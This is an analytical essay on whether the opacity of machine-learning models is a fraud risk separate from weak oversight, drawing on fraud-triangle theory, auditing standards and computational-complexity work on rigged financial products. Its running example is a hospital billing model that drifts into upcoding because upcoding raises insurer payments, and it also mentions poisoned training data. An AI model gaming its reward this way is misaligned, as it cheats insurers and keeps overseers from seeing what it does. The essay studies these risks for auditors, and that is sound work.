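# Technical opacity as a fraud risk in machine-learning systems, compared with weak human oversight

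## Fraud, the fraud triangle and what makes a model opaque

Technical opacity is the difficulty of working out why a machine-learning model gives the outputs it gives, even for a competent person who has access to it. Organisations use such models to approve loans, set prices and prepare bills, so the models can be used for fraud. Some writers on auditing hold that opacity is therefore a separate fraud risk from weak oversight, meaning human checking that is missing, careless or powerless. Others reply that fraud theory has long covered this risk under the term "opportunity", and that an opaque model is one more place where a dishonest act can go unnoticed. The answer affects which remedies an organisation should choose. Adding reviewers with the power to stop a transaction addresses weak oversight, but it may not help at all if they can look at every transaction and still not know why the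 model produced it.

One example is a hospital billing model that reads patients' records, assigns the diagnosis codes on which insurers base their payments, and is rewarded in training according to what the insurers pay. Upcoding means billing for a more serious diagnosis or a more expensive service than the record supports. *The AI-Fraud Diamond* (Zweers, Dey and Bhaumik, 2025) describes how a billing system might begin to favour upcoded diagnoses, without being told to, because it learns that they bring faster approvals and higher reimbursement. The hospital gains at the insurer's expense, but it is not obvious that anyone has lied.

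### What counts as fraud

Auditors distinguish fraud from error by intent. The current international definition comes from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's (IAASB) *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to audits of financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. It defines fraud as an intentional act "involving the use of deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage". A billing clerk who types the wrong code by mistake has made an error, but one who picks a more expensive code to reach a revenue target has committed fraud, even though the two bills may be identical. The classical view, in the words of the Journal of Accountancy, is that "books don't commit fraud; people do", and under the standard the people who may commit it are managers, the board members who oversee them, other staff and outsiders.

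The definition has two limits that matter for the billing model. First, it lists only people as possible perpetrators, so under this standard a model can be the instrument of a fraud but not its perpetrator. Second, the standard applies to audits of financial statements. The IAASB acknowledges that fraud is a broader legal concept and that auditors do not determine whether fraud has legally occurred. It also warns that procedures that work well for finding errors may fail to find fraud, which is plausible because people who commit fraud try to hide it.

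In this dispute, algorithmic fraud means deception for gain that works through the outputs of an automated decision system. Whether it requires a person's intent is contested. Zweers and colleagues describe fraud in AI systems as intentional misuse, but elsewhere allow that AI-enabled deception may involve no clear human intent. Their classification also extends well beyond the billing case, covering deepfakes, phishing messages and model theft as well as manipulated training data and manipulated decisions. Deepfake scams fall outside the narrower definition used here, because in them a person deceives another person with fabricated video or sound. The victim struggles to recognise a fake, whereas the insurer struggles to know why a system reached a decision. Software that detects fraudulent claims also falls outside this definition, because its model is used to find fraud.

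### Where the fraud triangle came from

Most auditors learn the fraud triangle, the theory that fraud occurs where pressure, perceived opportunity and rationalization meet. It began with long interviews that the sociologist Donald Cressey conducted between 1949 and 1951 with 133 men imprisoned for embezzlement or similar crimes. They were held in three penitentiaries, in Illinois, California and Indiana. According to *The Fraud Triangle and Tax Evasion* (Lederman, 2021), Cressey wanted to know why some people in positions of financial trust violate that trust while others in much the same positions, or the same people earlier, do not. He therefore left out anyone who had taken the job meaning to steal.

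Cressey used analytic induction, in which a researcher states a hypothesis, looks for a case that contradicts it, and rewrites the hypothesis whenever one turns up. His first hypothesis was that embezzlers had learned at work to regard some violations as merely technical. He dropped it when prisoners told him they had known all along that what they did was illegal. A later version made a financial emergency the trigger, but some of the men had come through other emergencies, perhaps worse ones, without stealing. He published the final version in *Other People's Money* (1953), concluding that trusted people violate that trust when three conditions are met. They see themselves as having a financial problem they cannot share, such as a gambling debt or a failing business. They realise that they can secretly solve it by abusing their position. And they can describe the act to themselves in words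 that let them still see themselves as trustworthy, most often by saying that they are only "borrowing".

The second of these conditions became "opportunity", which for Cressey depended on the embezzler's perception. The man had to see that his job offered a secret way out; merely holding the job was not enough. In *Application and Verification of the Differential Association Theory*, Cressey (1952) reported that all but one of the men said anyone in their position would have had the skill to do the same. One accountant had learned his methods in classes on how to detect embezzlement. The skills came from the ordinary routine of the work, and the men usually needed them to hide the theft, since taking the money was simple. Many added that they had been on good terms with the people who should have checked their work. From the start, then, perceived opportunity included a way to hide the theft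 as well as a way to commit it, and lax checking was part of what embezzlers perceived.

In the hospital, then, the question is how likely a manager under revenue pressure thinks an inflated code is to pass. The manager may be wrong, and may commit fraud despite a diligent auditor because they think nobody samples the bills, or stay honest because they never notice a serious weakness in the controls.

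### From embezzlement to auditing standards

Cressey never used the phrase "fraud triangle", as Tickner and Button (2021) point out in *Deconstructing the origins of Cressey's Fraud Triangle*. They also argue that two of his three factors grew out of work by Svend Riemer, a sociologist who wrote on embezzlement in the early 1940s, and that Riemer deserves equal credit. Lederman gives Riemer less credit. Riemer studied embezzlers in a Swedish prison clinic and was mainly interested in their psychiatric condition, and Cressey had tried and discarded a hypothesis based partly on Riemer's work.

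Accountants extended a theory of embezzlement into a theory of fraud. In 1979 Steve Albrecht and four other researchers began a study for the accounting firm KPMG. They drew up 82 warning signs and sorted them into situational pressures, opportunities and personal integrity. The financial problem no longer had to be a secret; heavy debts or losses were enough. The opportunities included careless internal controls and openings that people make for themselves, for instance by modifying computer programs. Albrecht later decided that Cressey's "rationalization" was a better label than "integrity". The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants built the three factors into its fraud standard in 2002, and the IAASB still uses them to define fraud risk factors as events or conditions that indicate an incentive or pressure, provide an opportunity, or show an attitude or rationalization that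 justifies the act.

In the auditing standards that Lederman quotes, perceived opportunity still depends on an individual's belief that he or she can override internal control. But Lokanan (2015), in *Challenges to the fraud triangle*, observes that the accounting literature has examined opportunity in the context of weak internal controls. This changes opportunity from a belief held by the offender to a defect in the organisation. Auditors have a fair reason for the change, since they can inspect controls but not beliefs. Even so, it narrows the concept, and anyone who defines opportunity as weak oversight has adopted the narrower version.

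### How good the evidence is

The evidence for the fraud triangle is weaker than its place in the standards suggests. Cressey interviewed only men who had been caught, convicted and imprisoned, and he had no comparison group of trusted people who stayed honest. He treated each man as his own control because each had once been a non-violator, but this relied on prisoners' memories of what they had thought years before. A man may well have invented his excuse afterwards to ease his guilt, or may have called his problem unshareable to explain why he had not asked for help. Lederman sets out these objections and notes that Cressey saw few practical uses for the theory in preventing or detecting embezzlement.

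Later studies support some of the doubts. Gwynn Nettler, writing in 1974 about six large Canadian embezzlements, found that only one fit Cressey's account. The other five offenders simply wanted things they could not afford and found a way to get other people's money. Dorothy Zietz's 1981 study of women in a California prison found that some had stolen to pay for a husband's or child's medical care, a problem they had little reason to hide. *Looking Back at Other People's Money* (Klenowski and Copes, 2013) re-examined Cressey's account with 25 men in federal prison. About half mentioned no unshareable problem, but the evidence for self-justifying talk was strong.

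Opportunity fared better, and Zietz found that it applied just as Cressey had described. But that finding shows little, because everyone who embezzles has had a chance to do so, and interviews with offenders cannot show how many honest colleagues had the same chance and didn't take it. This line of research does not measure how much additional opportunity raises the likelihood of fraud, which is what we would want to know about an opaque model. Lokanan goes further and argues that no existing model of fraud can explain most corporate frauds, citing cases at Walmart, Lehman Brothers and KPMG in which he finds collusion and no personal financial trouble. The triangle is still useful as a list of things to ask about, but it is too weak as a causal theory for us to expect that adding a new condition would improve its predictions.

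### The other fraud diamond

The best-known attempt to add a condition to the fraud triangle is the fraud diamond, which David Wolfe and Dana Hermanson proposed in 2004. Its fourth condition is capability. They reasoned that an opportunity for fraud is useless to someone who cannot recognise and exploit it, repeatedly if need be. *Feels Like Fraud* (Parlier, Hermanson and colleagues, 2025) describes capability as the specific skills a fraud requires, such as intelligence, the ability to lie and the ability to cope with stress. The fraud diamond is easy to confuse with the AI-Fraud Diamond of 2025, whose fourth condition is technical opacity.

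AGA, an American association for government accountants, objects that capability need not be a fourth element, because one can count a fraudster's character traits under pressure and his abilities under opportunity. Lederman partly agrees, since Cressey's perceived opportunity already seems to include the skill to exploit it. But he notes that Wolfe and Hermanson had practised, repeat offenders in mind, whereas Cressey was explaining a first offence. The dispute over opacity is similar, except that opacity, unlike capability, is a property of the system rather than the fraudster.

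### Written rules and trained models

Traditional billing software follows rules that people wrote. For example, a rule might assign code A if the record shows pneumonia and the patient needed a ventilator, and code B otherwise. Anyone who can read the rule can tell why a bill carries code A. If the rule is dishonest, its text shows that, and the change log probably records who wrote it and when.

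A trained model contains no such rules. Engineers begin with a formula that has a great many adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. In one of the simplest kinds of model, the software first turns a patient's record into a list of numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ (age, a blood-oxygen reading, a 1 or a 0 for whether some word occurs in the doctor's notes) and then computes a score for each possible code:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

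The model assigns the code with the highest score. Each code has its own weights w and constant b, which are the model's parameters and start at arbitrary values. Training runs the model on past records, measures how well its outputs do on a chosen quantity, adjusts the parameters slightly to improve that quantity, and repeats these steps a very large number of times. The quantity might be agreement with experienced human coders' choices, but in the hospital's case it is the money that insurers pay. The engineers choose the records, the formula and the quantity, but nobody chooses the individual weights, and nobody need have decided that a ventilator should lead to code A.

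A careful person can still read such a model when it has eight inputs, because a large weight on an input shows what drives the score. A neural network is harder to read because it computes many weighted sums at once, passes each through a simple function that bends or cuts off the result, and feeds the results into further weighted sums. It repeats this layer upon layer, with parameters that can number in the billions. Anyone could check each step of the arithmetic, but unlike the written rule, the arithmetic does not give a reason why this patient received this code.

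### Three sources of opacity

People use "opaque" to describe several different problems. The usual reference for distinguishing them is sociologist Jenna Burrell's article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), which separates deliberate secrecy, a lack of technical knowledge, and a mismatch between how a model works and how people reason.

The simplest source of opacity is secrecy. The firm that sold the hospital its billing model may refuse to show anyone the parameters or training records because they are valuable or embarrassing. Another source is lack of knowledge, as when the insurer's investigator obtains all of this material but lacks the specialist skills in code and statistics to read it. Even with full access and those skills, there remains a mismatch between how the model computes and how people reason. Tuning a model across thousands of inputs at once does not require its steps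 to correspond to human concepts. One of Burrell's examples was a small neural network for recognising handwritten digits, whose inner units did not correspond to the loops and strokes a person would use to explain what makes an 8 an 8. Likewise, the billing model may have no unit that corresponds to "severe pneumonia", and none will be labelled "this insurer rarely objects".

The dispute about fraud is mainly about the mismatch, because the other two sources of opacity have known remedies. A contract, a regulator or a court can compel the vendor to open its files, and a hospital can train its auditors or hire people who already have the skill to read them. If upcoding persists because the files stay shut or the auditors cannot read them, some person or institution has fallen short, which the old idea of opportunity already covers. But if the hospital's best engineer has every parameter and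 still cannot tell whether the model has learned to recognise sicker patients or more generous insurers, no one has neglected a check, unless putting such a model into service was itself neglect. Zweers and colleagues cite Burrell when they describe systems that resist oversight by nature, and of the three sources only the mismatch can support so strong a claim.

Technical opacity ranges from hardly any in a weighted sum of eight inputs to a great deal in a large neural network, so an auditor has to ask how opaque a given model is. It also rarely occurs alone. A vendor that doesn't want to open its files can claim that nobody would understand them anyway, and the hospital can't check that claim while the files stay closed.

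## Deciding whether opacity is separate from opportunity

The AI-Fraud Diamond, which Zweers and colleagues proposed in August 2025, treats opacity as a fraud condition separate from opportunity. Whether it is separate depends on what they mean by opportunity. If the word covers anything that lets a fraud go unnoticed, an unreadable model is an opportunity by definition, and opacity is not a separate condition.

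### The argument for a fourth condition

Zweers and colleagues use "opportunity" more narrowly, to mean a gap in governance that people exploit, as when nobody audits a system or nobody answers for its results. In their example, someone has set up an AI system to reclassify invoices in the company's favour, even where this breaches a contract, and the system keeps doing so because no department has the job of checking its output. They blame the institution for this "rather than any inherent quality of the technology".

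An organisation can close such a gap by assigning someone to oversee the system. They argue that the fraud triangle rests on the assumption that this person can see what the system did, reconstruct how it happened and connect it with a human decision. With many machine-learning models, the person can't. Skewed training data or a hidden goal can build a fraudulent pattern into the model itself, and the pattern may survive even in a well-governed organisation because nobody understands the model well enough to challenge it. They therefore conclude that opacity is separate from opportunity.

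If opportunity consists of gaps in governance, and some models would stay hard to understand even without those gaps, then opacity is distinct from opportunity. This doesn't make opacity a condition of fraud, since many features of a billing system are distinct from weak governance and have nothing to do with fraud. Zweers and colleagues supply the missing step by considering intent. Opacity makes a model's outputs hard to explain when auditors examine it for fairness, but when they look for fraud, it may also hide whether a wrong output was deliberate.

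This point is weaker than it looks. A model's parameters may contain a suspicious pattern, but they seldom show who wanted it there. If a hospital manager told the engineers to favour expensive codes, an investigator could find the evidence in emails, the objective the engineers chose and the change log, even if the model were unreadable. Zweers and colleagues themselves call access to a model's documentation and development records especially powerful in fraud audits. An investigator who could follow every step the model took to reach code A would still not know whether anyone had intended that result. Opacity matters more before anyone is under suspicion, when the auditor is trying to work out whether the model responds to illness or to money.

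The Diamond also applies pressure and rationalization to the organisation rather than the individual. A lender that needs investors might set its loan-approval system to rate risky applicants as safe. Its staff might then share the excuse that they are only optimising performance, and Zweers and colleagues remark that such excuses are easier to make when a system is hard to interpret. This somewhat weakens their own proposal, because if opacity makes fraud easier to excuse as well as to hide, it may contribute to fraud by strengthening conditions already in the triangle.

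### How much of AI fraud involves opacity

Zweers and colleagues sort AI fraud into five categories: input data manipulation, model exploitation and evasion, algorithmic decision manipulation, synthetic misinformation and deception, and unregulated AI and ethics fraud. They argue that all five involve a lack of visibility, and they emphasise this by italicising a word or phrase in their account of each: "invisible", "harder to detect", "opaque", "detection becomes harder" and "undetected". These terms don't all mean the same thing, and most of them would also describe fraud that involves no machine learning, such as forging a cheque.

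The word "opaque" appears in the account of decision manipulation, where technical opacity matters most. A lender might knowingly deploy a model that reproduces old patterns of discrimination and present it as neutral. Rejected applicants would struggle to show otherwise if nobody could say why the model had turned them down. Even here, opacity isn't always necessary to hide discrimination. An organisation can also show auditors a carefully chosen sample of its decisions, which works just as well when the decisions come from written rules.

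Opacity can help someone who manipulates input data. Nobody can see the effect of a few planted training records by inspecting the finished parameters, although a careful check of the records themselves might find them. Opacity can also help with some attacks on models, such as those that use adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model get them wrong. These attacks exploit behaviour that the model's makers did not foresee. Model theft is also an attack on a model, but it does not require opacity, because the thief sends the model many queries and builds a copy from the answers.

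Synthetic misinformation doesn't depend on opacity either, since its victims are people who fail to recognise a fake. Under unregulated AI, Zweers and colleagues include "shadow AI", the tools that employees use without approval, which is a clear case of weak oversight. They also include "ethics washing", in which an organisation makes superficial ethical commitments or overstates what its AI can do. Their example is Joonko, whose chief executive faced fraud charges over false advertising of its AI and its client base. Those charges concerned what the executive told people, regardless of how the software worked.

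The categories therefore give little support to the idea that AI fraud as a whole needs a fourth condition. They do support the narrower claim that fraud carried out through a trained model's decisions needs one, and that claim covers the hospital's billing model.

### What four auditors thought

To find out whether practitioners would accept the Diamond, Zweers and colleagues interviewed four audit professionals linked to two of the Big Four, the world's largest accounting firms. The interviews were semi-structured, so everyone got the same core questions but the interviewer could follow up unexpected answers. The questions covered fraud in complex systems, the limits of the fraud triangle, opacity as a structural risk, the Diamond itself and the difficulties of using it. The interviewees from one firm were a consultant in fraud risk management and a senior director who worked on soft controls,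 which concern culture and behaviour more than formal checks. Those from the other were a senior associate in finance and a former auditor who had become a doctoral researcher in IT auditing.

All four thought that fraud was getting harder to detect as systems grew more complex, but they split evenly on whether opacity was a form of opportunity or a separate risk. The senior director counted it as opportunity because a complex or unclear system "creates space to act unnoticed". The consultant agreed, and also counted a lack of technical knowledge as opportunity. The former auditor thought the risk was separate, since fraud might happen "because no one can see the system at all" and not because someone had spotted a gap. Zweers and colleagues say the senior associate also saw it as separate, quoting the remark that the structure of an AI system "can shape the opportunity". That remark could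 just as easily support the opposite view, since it describes opacity as something that acts on opportunity.

The two-two split also makes the positions sound firmer than they were. The researchers' table of arguments lists one argument from each interviewee for the fourth condition and one against it. It has the consultant saying both that the risk goes beyond opportunity when systems are too complex to audit and that opacity is just a modern form of opportunity. The senior director thought that naming opacity would expose blind spots, but feared that it would become a vague label without a clear definition. The senior associate saw blind spots that come from a system's design, but worried that a fourth condition would make the triangle less simple. The former auditor believed that the triangle misses fraud without clear intent, but doubted that most audit teams had the skills to assess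 opacity.

Four interviews are enough to show that informed practitioners can give either answer, and why, but not how auditors in general would divide. The participants split exactly by firm, which might reflect the firms' training, the four people's specialities or chance, and two people from each firm are too few to tell. The researchers say that the sample is not representative and that nobody has tried the Diamond in a real audit. They were also asking about their own proposal, and one of their themes already described opacity as a structural risk, so the participants were reacting to the idea rather than arriving at it themselves. Even a much larger survey could only tell us what auditors believe about opaque models, not whether such models lead to more fraud.

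### Complexity in the auditing standards

The auditing standards suggest that opportunity includes more than gaps in governance. In an appendix to its revised fraud standard, the IAASB gives examples of fraud risk factors under each of the triangle's three conditions. Many of the examples under opportunity are failures of governance, such as a single manager who dominates the company or the absence of a whistleblower programme. But the list also includes highly complex transactions, figures based on estimates that are "difficult to corroborate", and an IT environment that is too complex for the nature of the business. For theft of assets, the IAASB adds managers' inadequate understanding of IT, which lets IT staff steal.

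An estimate can be hard to corroborate even in a well-run organisation. A hospital that has sent out its bills must estimate how much insurers will eventually pay, and its finance department can't be sure of the answer however carefully it works. A dishonest manager can inflate the estimate within that range of uncertainty. Appointing another reviewer helps only a little, because the reviewer can't know the answer either. The IAASB still counts this as an opportunity for fraud. Its concept of opportunity is therefore wider than the one Zweers and colleagues use, and already covers things that are hard to check.

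Auditors can also separate such things from bad governance. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 315 (Revised July 2020) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the UK audit regulator's version of the international standard on assessing risk, defines two kinds of risk. Inherent risk is how susceptible an assertion in the financial statements, such as management's claim that the hospital really earned the revenue it reports, is to a material misstatement before the auditor considers any controls. Control risk is the risk that the organisation's own controls will fail to prevent such a misstatement, or to detect and correct it in time. The auditor has to assess the two separately. The standard lists complexity as a source of inherent risk, along with subjectivity, change, uncertainty and management bias. According to the accountancy body ACCA, complexity arises from the nature of the information or from the way it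 is prepared. The way it is prepared includes the use of a neural network to turn patients' records into bills.

The IAASB connects these ideas with the triangle in paragraph A24 of its fraud standard. Complexity or uncertainty may create opportunities that leave the accounts susceptible to fraud, which the auditor assesses as inherent risk, before considering controls. Opportunities may also come from conditions in the organisation's system of internal control, and those affect control risk. So an auditor at the hospital can record the unreadable billing model under inherent risk and the missing reviewer under control risk, while listing both as opportunities. This preserves the distinction Zweers and colleagues want between a system that is hard to understand and an organisation that isn't overseeing it, without adding a fourth condition to the triangle.

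Textbooks often write the relation between the two risks as a product:

risk of material misstatement = inherent risk × control risk

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 40% chance of the model materially inflating the hospital's revenue if nobody checks it (the inherent risk), and that reviewers would miss the problem half the time (the control risk). The combined risk is 20%. Reviewers who missed it only a quarter of the time would lower that to 10%, and so would a more readable model that halved the inherent risk. But this calculation assumes that either factor can change without affecting the other. If the reviewers can't tell whether the model is responding to sicker patients or to more generous insurers, hiring more of them may leave the control risk close to a half. Opacity can then raise the inherent risk and also limit how effective any control can be. It may also cause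 the outside auditor's own tests to miss the problem, which the FRC treats separately as detection risk.

This lends some support to the case for the Diamond. An auditor who writes only that control risk is high leaves out the cause, and the hospital may respond by hiring reviewers who can't help. The auditor can avoid this by recording why the controls fail, but the standard's headings alone won't ensure this.

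Zweers and colleagues could fairly object that a complex transaction is not much like a neural network. People wrote the contracts, and a good enough specialist can usually work through them, so the difficulty is closer to a lack of expertise than to a mismatch with human reasoning. The IT example is also an imperfect fit, since a billing model may be exactly as complex as its task requires. Hard-to-corroborate estimates are a better reply to the objection, because they are difficult even for a specialist. They also show that intent can be hidden without an opaque model. The IAASB says that in areas of judgment such as accounting estimates, an auditor will find it difficult to determine whether a misstatement comes from fraud or error.

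The auditing standards also don't support treating every opaque model as a failure of governance because the hospital could have declined to use it. A company chooses to enter into complex transactions, but the auditor still assesses their complexity before looking at controls. If every risk an organisation chose to run counted as weak governance, there would be hardly any inherent risk left to assess.

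The standards settle less than they may seem to. A financial auditor is concerned with an upcoded bill only if it helps make the hospital's accounts materially wrong, and an insurer's investigator has no duty to follow the standards. Still, the standards show that auditors, who have long experience of fraud, classify complexity under opportunity.

### Whether naming opacity makes auditors look for it

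A practical reply is that auditors may overlook opacity if it is placed under opportunity, even if it logically belongs there, and that giving it its own corner would force them to consider it. Two experiments on auditors are relevant, although neither was about AI.

The closer study, *The effect of alternative fraud model use on auditors’ fraud risk judgments* (2015), tested the older fraud diamond, in which the fourth condition is the offender's capability. The researchers randomly assigned 89 auditors a practice aid based on either the triangle or that diamond, and a case with either a low-risk or a high-risk chief executive. Auditors who used the diamond rated fraud risk significantly higher, so naming an extra condition seems to change what auditors conclude. But a higher rating isn't necessarily more accurate, and an aid that raised every rating would also lead auditors to investigate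 honest clients. A factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, gave initial support to three components instead of four: pressure, opportunity, and a broader form of capability that included rationalization.

The other experiment, reported in *Decomposition of Fraud-Risk Assessments and Auditors' Sensitivity to Fraud Cues* (Wilks and Zimbelman, 2004), involved 52 practising audit managers. It tested whether managers who rated attitude, opportunity and incentive separately before giving an overall rating would pay more attention to warning signs when the client's management seemed trustworthy. Those managers did respond more to evidence about opportunity and incentive, but apparently only when it pointed to low risk. When it pointed to high risk, they responded no more than managers who gave only an overall rating. Rating the factors separately seems to have helped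 auditors recognise low-risk clients more than high-risk ones, whereas the Diamond's supporters need the opposite result.

Extra headings also have a drawback, and several were proposed before opacity. *Revisiting the Fraud Triangle in Corporate Frauds* (2025) describes a fraud pentagon that added arrogance in 2012 and a fraud hexagon that added collusion in 2019, then proposes a seventh element. Each addition arguably draws attention to something auditors might miss, but a checklist item does the same. An audit firm could add "a model whose outputs nobody can explain" to its examples of opportunity without changing the triangle.

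### When nobody perceives the chance

A more theoretical reply is that the fraud triangle describes a person, and some cases may not involve one. The IAASB, like Cressey, writes of a "perceived opportunity", but if a billing model drifts into upcoding because upcoding pays, there may be nobody who perceives an opportunity.

That is correct, but a fourth condition doesn't help much, because a model doesn't feel pressure or rationalize its conduct either. Zweers and colleagues attribute pressure and rationalization to the organisation instead. But an organisation consists of people, and some of them may well notice that nobody can interpret the model. A manager who believes that no auditor could explain the model's codes has perceived a way to inflate bills in secret, which is opportunity as Cressey described it. The consultant in the interviews warned that few people really understand IT and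 that those who do "can take a lot of advantage".

Opacity that someone notices and exploits is therefore an ordinary perceived opportunity. If nobody notices it, there is no offender for the fraud triangle to explain, and whether the overbilling is fraud is disputed. Opacity is not a fourth condition of the triangle in either case.

### A theory that starts from the system

Freeman (2025), in *Fraud and complexity theory*, starts with the system rather than the individual offender. He treats fraud as an emergent property of a complex adaptive system, meaning a pattern that arises as many parts react and adjust to one another. He builds on Fraud Field Theory, which researchers at the University of Portsmouth devised to explain a rise in fraud. It describes a threat field of forces that create opportunities for fraud and a safeguard field of controls and policies that oppose them. Freeman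 rearranges the theory to put opportunities at its centre, at the points where the two fields meet.

He presented the idea to counter-fraud professionals in 2026. According to Kimbell's summary of the talk, *Beyond the Fraud Triangle* (2026), he wants to ask why fraud happens instead of why people commit it. He also counts opportunities that nobody has noticed yet, which Cressey's theory leaves out. This fits an opaque model fairly well. At the hospital, an opportunity exists wherever the model's reward is based on insurers' payments and reviewers can't see what it has learned, whether or not any manager is aware of the opportunity. On this account, opacity doesn't need its own corner of the fraud triangle, but opportunity is no longer the same as weak governance.

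The evidence so far is thin. Freeman describes the 2025 argument as conceptual, and its causal loop diagrams, in which arrows show how one factor raises or lowers another, illustrate the theory without testing it. He has since run computer simulations in which thousands of virtual agents interact. Kimbell reports that one set compared five ways of dividing effort between preventing and detecting fraud, and that the mixes that favored prevention did better on all three measures of success. Detection deterred fraud when it worked, but failed attempts at detection could encourage fraud by teaching the agents that offenders don't get caught. If that holds for people, reviewers who keep passing an opaque model's inflated bills might do some harm by teaching the staff that review catches nothing.

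A simulation of this kind works out the consequences of the rules its author gave the agents, so it can show that a mechanism is possible but not that it operates in hospitals. Using one also doesn't require abandoning the triangle. Davis and Pesch (2013), in *Fraud dynamics and controls in organizations*, had already built a model in which fraud emerges from interacting agents who may have a motive, an opportunity and a favourable attitude, close to the triangle's three conditions. According to Kimbell, Freeman too regards theories of individual behaviour as valid but insufficient. His approach is a better guide than the triangle to where an opaque model fits, though an auditor can't use it to estimate how much risk the model adds.

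### Labels and facts

Much of this dispute is about labels. The senior director who files opacity under opportunity and the former auditor who wants it separate could agree about everything that would happen at the hospital and still draw different diagrams. The choice matters in one respect, which is that an auditor who has learned that opportunity means weak oversight may find diligent reviewers, mark opportunity as low and look no further. Either the Diamond or a careful reading of paragraph A24 would guard against that mistake.

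The factual dispute is about how much risk remains once oversight is as good as an organisation can make it. For example, two hospitals might face the same financial pressure and have equally skilled reviewers with the same authority and full access to the files, but one assigns its codes by written rules and the other by a neural network. If upcoding goes undetected for about as long at both, opacity adds little risk. If it goes undetected for longer at the hospital with the network, and extra reviewers don't close the gap, opacity is a risk that oversight fails to remove, however it is classified. Neither the four interviews nor the experiments on auditors nor the simulations measured this.

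Either result is plausible. Reviewers may not need to understand a model to detect upcoding, since they can compare its codes with the patients' records and see that the bills are too high. Opacity would then matter much less for detecting upcoding than for explaining it. But the comparison works only for faults that appear in the cases someone checks, and computer scientists have proved that for certain kinds of model even full disclosure can fail to expose deliberate manipulation.

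## Why full disclosure may not expose manipulation

The strongest theoretical reason for separating opacity from weak oversight comes from finance. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) describes a market in which the seller publishes the exact contents of every product and buyers check them as carefully as any real buyer could. If a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, the seller can still rig the products without being caught.

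### How a collateralized debt obligation works

The products are collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool many loans and distribute the repayments in a fixed order of priority. In a shorter article of the same title, Arora and colleagues give the example of a bank with 100 mortgages, each of which yields $1 million, or nothing if the borrower defaults. If one borrower in ten defaults, the pool brings in $90 million. The bank sells the right to the first $80 million, called the senior tranche, and keeps the right to the rest, called the junior tranche. Senior investors lose money only if more than 20 borrowers default, and the chance of this is below one in a thousand if defaults are independent.

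Economists expect a collateralized debt obligation (CDO) to protect buyers from a seller who knows more than they do. They call the bad assets "lemons", after George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. If a good car is worth $1,000 and one car in five is worthless, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800, so the owners of good cars may withdraw and leave only lemons for sale. A CDO makes the buyer's ignorance less costly. Suppose the bank knows that 15% of its borrowers will default, but the buyer believes only 10% will. The whole pool is worth $5 million less than the buyer thinks, but the senior tranche loses only about $150,000 on average, because the junior tranche absorbs nearly all the extra losses.

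That reasoning applies to a bank that puts all its loans into one pool. Arora and colleagues asked what happens when a bank has too many loans for that and must divide them among many CDOs.

### How a seller can rig the grouping

In their model, the loans come in classes, such as mortgages from one state to borrowers with similar credit scores. Each loan in a good class has an even chance of being repaid, and every loan in a lemon class defaults. The seller knows which classes are lemons, while buyers know only roughly how many there might be. Each product combines loans from many classes. In the simplest version, a product pays a fixed sum unless defaults exceed a threshold, in which case it pays nothing.

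Suppose, with invented figures, that a product contains 400 loans and fails if more than 230 of them default. Without lemons, about 200 loans default, give or take about 10, and roughly one product in a thousand fails. If 1% of the classes are lemons and the seller spreads them at random, each product gets about four bad loans, and only about two products in a thousand fail. But if the seller packs 60 bad loans into one product, those 60 default along with about half of the other 340, for a total of about 230, and the product fails roughly half the time. In an earlier draft, Arora, Barak and colleagues (2009) compared this to an election in which a bloc of about √n of the n voters has a good chance of deciding the result if everyone else votes at random.

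The seller does this to a limited number of products, which Arora and colleagues call the booby trap, and profits by keeping whatever the loans bring in beyond what the products pay out. Buyers can lose more than the lemons would have cost them directly, because a failed product pays nothing even though many of its good loans were repaid. If there are N classes, n of them lemons, and M products with D loans each, then the lemons cost buyers roughly the following, ignoring constants and slowly growing terms:

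honest grouping: n × N / (M√D)

rigged grouping: n × √(N / M)

Without CDOs the cost would be n. With four classes for every product and 400 loans in each, an honest grouping lowers it to about n/5, while a rigged one raises it to about 2n. The cost can't exceed n with more conventional CDOs, which lose value gradually once defaults pass the threshold, but on the same figures rigging still raises it from about n/100 to about n/10. Requiring the seller to keep the junior tranche doesn't prevent this kind of cheating, though many people thought it would deter it.

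### Why buyers can't find the booby trap

A buyer with unlimited computing power could detect tampering even without knowing which classes are lemons. The buyer would count, for every possible set of classes of the right size, how often its members appear in the same products. A random grouping almost never concentrates one set of classes so heavily in a few products, so finding such a concentration would reveal the tampering, and finding none would clear the seller.

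No real buyer can try every possible set of lemons, because with 10,000 classes, of which 100 are lemons, there are more than 10²⁴¹ sets. But a problem with a long exhaustive search isn't necessarily hard, because there may be a shortcut. Here, the buyer could count how many classes each pair of products has in common. In the invented example, two honest products would share about 16 classes and two rigged ones about 48, a difference that is easy to spot with a spreadsheet. If there were a million classes, with the same share of lemons, most pairs would share none, rigged or not, and this shortcut would fail.

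Some problems are easy to create but seem to have no shortcut to a solution. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with factoring. Anyone can multiply 7019 by 5683 on paper and get 39,888,977, but finding the two factors from 39,888,977 takes much longer. A computer can factor a number of this size instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to factor a 1,000-digit product of two large primes. Arora and colleagues imagine a contract that includes such a number and pays out if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, is the last digit of one of the number's factors. The seller, who made the number by multiplication, can estimate the contract's value, but Goldman Sachs could read every word of the contract and have "no idea what to pay for it".

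With CDOs, the hard problem is finding a pattern in how products draw on classes of loans. These links can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for every class of loan, a dot for every product, and a line joining each product to the classes it draws on. The lines fall at random in an honest market, but a seller can easily rig it by choosing a group of classes and a group of products and adding lines between them. The two groups then have more lines between them than chance would produce, and this is the hidden dense subgraph. The buyer sees the whole graph, but nothing on it shows which dots the seller chose.

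Arora and colleagues reviewed the known methods for finding such a group, including counting shared classes, counting small loops in the drawing, and several more elaborate techniques. Each method works if the planted group is large or dense enough. The researchers therefore chose sizes that all these methods would miss but that were still profitable for the seller. They assumed that no other efficient method would do better, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube.

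Even honest sellers have no known simple way to prove that their products contain no booby trap. *Complex Financial Products*, a commentary accompanying the shorter article, points out that buyers are either fooled or learn not to trust any seller.

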